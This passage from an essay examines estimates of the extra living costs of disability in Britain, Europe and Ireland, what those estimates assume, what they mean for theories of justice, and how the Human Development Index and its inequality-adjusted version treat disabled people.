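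For a single person below pension age, each point on the disability scale added about 4.6 per cent of income to the cost of living, give or take 2.9 percentage points. For a single pensioner, it added 7.8 per cent. At a score of 9, the extra cost was £70 a week for a younger person on an average income of £170, and £86 for a pensioner on £122. Couples generally faced lower costs as a share of income, probably in part because one partner cared for the other without pay. The method counts that care as a saving, even though it places a burden on the carer.

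Britain already paid benefits meant to cover the extra costs of disability, but at least half of the people who faced these costs received nothing. When Zaidi and Burchardt subtracted the estimated costs from people's incomes, the poverty rate among disabled people rose from 35.1 to 60.8 per cent, and the rate for the whole population from 25.1 to 28.1 per cent.

The subtraction probably makes these rises too large, because it treats the extra money a disabled person would need to catch up as money already lost. For a severely disabled single pensioner, with a score of 17, the estimated cost was £162 a week, more than the average income of £122. Subtracting it from that average gives an income of −£40. The equation implies that she lives about as well as a non-disabled pensioner on £33, which is desperate poverty but not a negative income.

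### Newer estimates

Morris and Zaidi (2020) made the widest recent comparison in *Estimating the extra costs of disability in European countries*, using a 2013 survey of about 20,000 people aged 50 to 65 in 14 European countries and Israel. Among those whose health limited the work they could do, the extra cost was 44 per cent of income when they measured living standards by whether a household could make ends meet, and 62 per cent when they used a list of things it could not afford. People who received disability benefits still faced extra costs of 30 to 40 per cent. On the first measure, national estimates ran from 28 per cent in Germany to 74 per cent in Sweden.

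Sweden's place at the top is surprising, since it has one of the more generous welfare states. Morris and Zaidi suggest that in a rich country it takes more money to reach the prevailing standard, much as the price of Smith's linen shirt depended on where the labourer lived. There may also be a technical reason. They describe their coefficients as standardised, meaning rescaled to the spread of each variable. The ratio of two such coefficients gives a share of income only if income and disability are equally spread out in the sample. If the coefficients are in fact standardised, the results are better evidence that costs rise steadily as health gets worse than that Swedes pay more than Germans.

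The estimates for Ireland do not have this problem. Doorley, Kakoulidou and Simon (2025), in *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability*, analysed 4,629 households surveyed in 2022. They put the cost at 59 per cent of income based on what households went without, and 52 per cent based on people's own reports of financial difficulty. They also report −b/a. The table applies the full formula to their first set of results.

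| Limitation in daily activities | −b/a | Extra income needed to catch up | Income loss with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 46% | 58% | 37% |
| Severe | 93% | 153% | 60% |
| Any | 59% | 80% | 44% |

A household with a severely limited member needs about two and a half times the income of a similar household to live as well, rather than just under twice as much. Doorley and colleagues also subtract their percentages from income, which raises the poverty rate among disabled people from 24 per cent to between 65 and 75 per cent. The average disabled household in their survey has €944 a week. Subtracting 59 per cent leaves €389, but by their equation the household lives as well as a non-disabled household on about €524. The true rise in poverty is therefore likely to be smaller, though still large.

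The Irish figures are higher than those the consultancy Indecon reported in 2021, which were 26 per cent for people with some limitations and 41 per cent for people with severe ones. Indecon used surveys from 2015 to 2018. Doorley and colleagues think costs may have risen during the pandemic and the inflation that followed, but they also define disability differently than Indecon did, so the higher figures do not establish that costs rose.

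### What the method assumes

The estimated cost depends on which goods go into the score. When Zaidi and Burchardt replaced savings with a list of household appliances and similar goods, the estimate for working-age couples with one disabled partner fell from 4.3 per cent of income per point to 1.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. They advise choosing an indicator as close as possible to something everyone values being able to do, such as getting out and about.

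That advice is hard to follow fully. If researchers scored people directly on how easily they get about, and found that disability lowered the score by 1 while a was still 0.5, the formula would imply that a disabled person needs 639 per cent more income. Perhaps no sum would be enough, because money buys only some of the mobility she lacks. The method gives sensible answers only when the score covers things that extra income can buy, such as holidays and a warm house.

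The method also requires disabled and non-disabled people to want these things equally. Disabled people might save more than others because they fear future expenses, or less because they expect shorter lives. Zaidi and Burchardt assume that such differences roughly cancel out. If disabled people in fact care less about saving, the method will count a difference of taste as a cost. Questions about making ends meet can instead underestimate the cost, because a woman who has got used to having little may report that she manages. Her contentment would distort the welfare measures Sen rejected in the same way.

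Poor people are also more likely to become disabled, which makes the extra cost of disability harder to measure. Someone who has done badly paid, dangerous work for 30 years may have a bad back and no savings, and would have had no savings even with a healthy back. A survey taken at a single time cannot show whether disability or low pay explains the lack of savings. Zaidi and Burchardt hoped to follow the same people before and after they became disabled, which would help separate the two.

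Unmet need is the biggest problem in measuring the extra cost of disability. Doorley and colleagues prefer the standard-of-living method to one based on spending partly because it takes account of unmet need. They also used the spending method on an older survey of 6,839 households, and found that a disabled adult needed only about 9 per cent more than another adult. They regard that figure as a lower bound, because a family cannot spend money it does not have. In a score based on living standards, a family that goes without heating to pay a carer at least counts as deprived.

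Comparing savings can capture the extra cost of heating, but not the cost of a carer someone needs and doesn't have. Imagine two blind men with the same income. One pays £60 a week for someone to read to him and so cannot save. The other has never found a reader, and saves the £60. If we judge their costs by their savings, only the first seems to face any, although the second is worse off. Zaidi and Burchardt found no significant extra costs for people whose main impairment was in seeing or hearing. Their costs may have been low, but some may have gone without help they needed.

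Iriss' *Disability and extra living costs* (2022), a review of the evidence, notes that costs depend on how accessible a person's surroundings are and how much she takes part in community life. A woman who never goes out pays no taxi fares, for example, so improving her life may raise her measured costs. Zaidi and Burchardt think British costs rose after the 1980s partly because more aids came on the market. The same effect may help explain why Morris and Zaidi, collecting earlier studies, list extra costs of only 8 to 9.5 per cent in Vietnam. These low figures don't show that disabled people in Vietnam are better at turning income into a good life than those in Sweden.

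### Which side the estimates help

These results are strong evidence against judging fairness by income alone. Even the lower estimates suggest that thousands of people officially counted as comfortable live as poor people do. But few philosophers judge fairness by income alone, and the method produces a sum of money, which a resource-based scheme could pay as easily as a capability-based one. Dworkin's insurance buyers would want to know what a disability costs before they chose their cover, and Rawls's lawmakers could use the same figure to set a benefit.

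Pogge would find these estimates of extra cost harder to use. He subtracts the standard costs of living in a place, such as the Alaskan's coat, but not costs that arise from a person's natural constitution. The surveys do not show how much of a wheelchair user's taxi bill is due to her impairment and how much to a bus company that never bought ramps, and on his view only the second part would give her a claim of justice.

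Some capability theorists, including Kuklys, have expressed capability in terms of money, and Sen suggested in 1997 that one might adjust a family's income downward to account for illiteracy. *Incomes, functionings and capabilities*, Burchardt's 2005 doctoral thesis, concludes that even simple adjustments of this kind improve measures of poverty, but that fuller measures of capability need more data than most surveys collect.

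The adjusted figure leaves out the part of the conversion handicap that money cannot remove. If a wheelchair user receives the 22 per cent from the earlier example, she can save as much and heat her flat as well as her neighbour, but she still cannot get up the steps of the town hall. Zaidi and Burchardt say explicitly that they estimate extra living costs and do not compare people's overall welfare. Their method therefore measures the part of Sen's case that a resource theorist can most easily accept. Measuring the disputed part would require a survey that records what people can do after they have received the money.

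The formula also does not determine whom a government should pay. It expresses the extra cost of disability as a percentage of income, so a cost of 22 per cent comes to £66 a week for a household on £300 and £440 for a household on £2,000. Neither Rawls nor Sen would want the state to pay the richer household more. Governments usually pay a flat rate, which covers a larger share of poorer households' costs.

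### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, the best-known measure inspired by the capability approach, applies to whole countries. The United Nations Development Programme has published it since 1990, when the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq devised it with Sen's help to draw governments' attention away from national income. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the capability approach defines development as the expansion of people's capabilities and values growth only as a means to it. The index combines life expectancy, education and average income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the first two describe people's lives, and they measure what people achieve rather than what they could have achieved.

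Pogge was right in 2002 that a government could raise its score by neglecting the people who are hardest to teach, but his objection applies more to the rule of maximizing a score than to the measure itself. The same problem arises with average income, which a country can raise by helping only people who are already productive.

In 2010 the Programme revised the index, replacing literacy and enrolment with the years of schooling that adults have had and that children can expect. It also began to combine the three parts by multiplying them and taking the cube root (the geometric mean), so a country can no longer fully make up for short lives with high incomes. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 now gets 0.62 instead of 0.70. But each part is still a national average, so the change did not answer Pogge's objection. In one way the new education measure is further from Sen's idea than the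 old one. Literacy is something a person can do, whereas a deaf pupil who sits through ten years of lessons without an interpreter counts as having ten years of schooling, whatever she has learned.

The same report introduced an inequality-adjusted version of the index, which comes closer to meeting the objection. It lowers each part of the index more when people share that part more unequally, in effect replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean across people. Suppose Rosa has had eight years of schooling and Milo, who is deaf, has had two. Another year costs $1,000 for Rosa and $3,000 for Milo, and the government has $3,000 to spend.

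| Spending | Years of schooling (Rosa, Milo) | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on Rosa | 11, 2 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| All on Milo | 8, 3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The government scores higher on the ordinary average if it neglects Milo, and higher on the adjusted average if it teaches him. But if a year of teaching Milo cost $5,000 and the government had only $5,000, it could instead give Rosa five more years. The geometric mean would then be 5.1 if it taught her and 4.9 if it taught him, so the government would again score higher by neglecting him. With the adjustment, teaching someone has to cost more before a government scores higher by ignoring them, but nobody is guaranteed a minimum.

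The adjusted index also treats health, schooling and income separately, so a country gets the same score whether or not the people who miss school are also the ones who die young. It still counts a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If a disabled man and his non-disabled neighbour each have $10,000, the index shows no inequality between them, although on the Irish estimates the disabled man would need about $18,000 to live as well.
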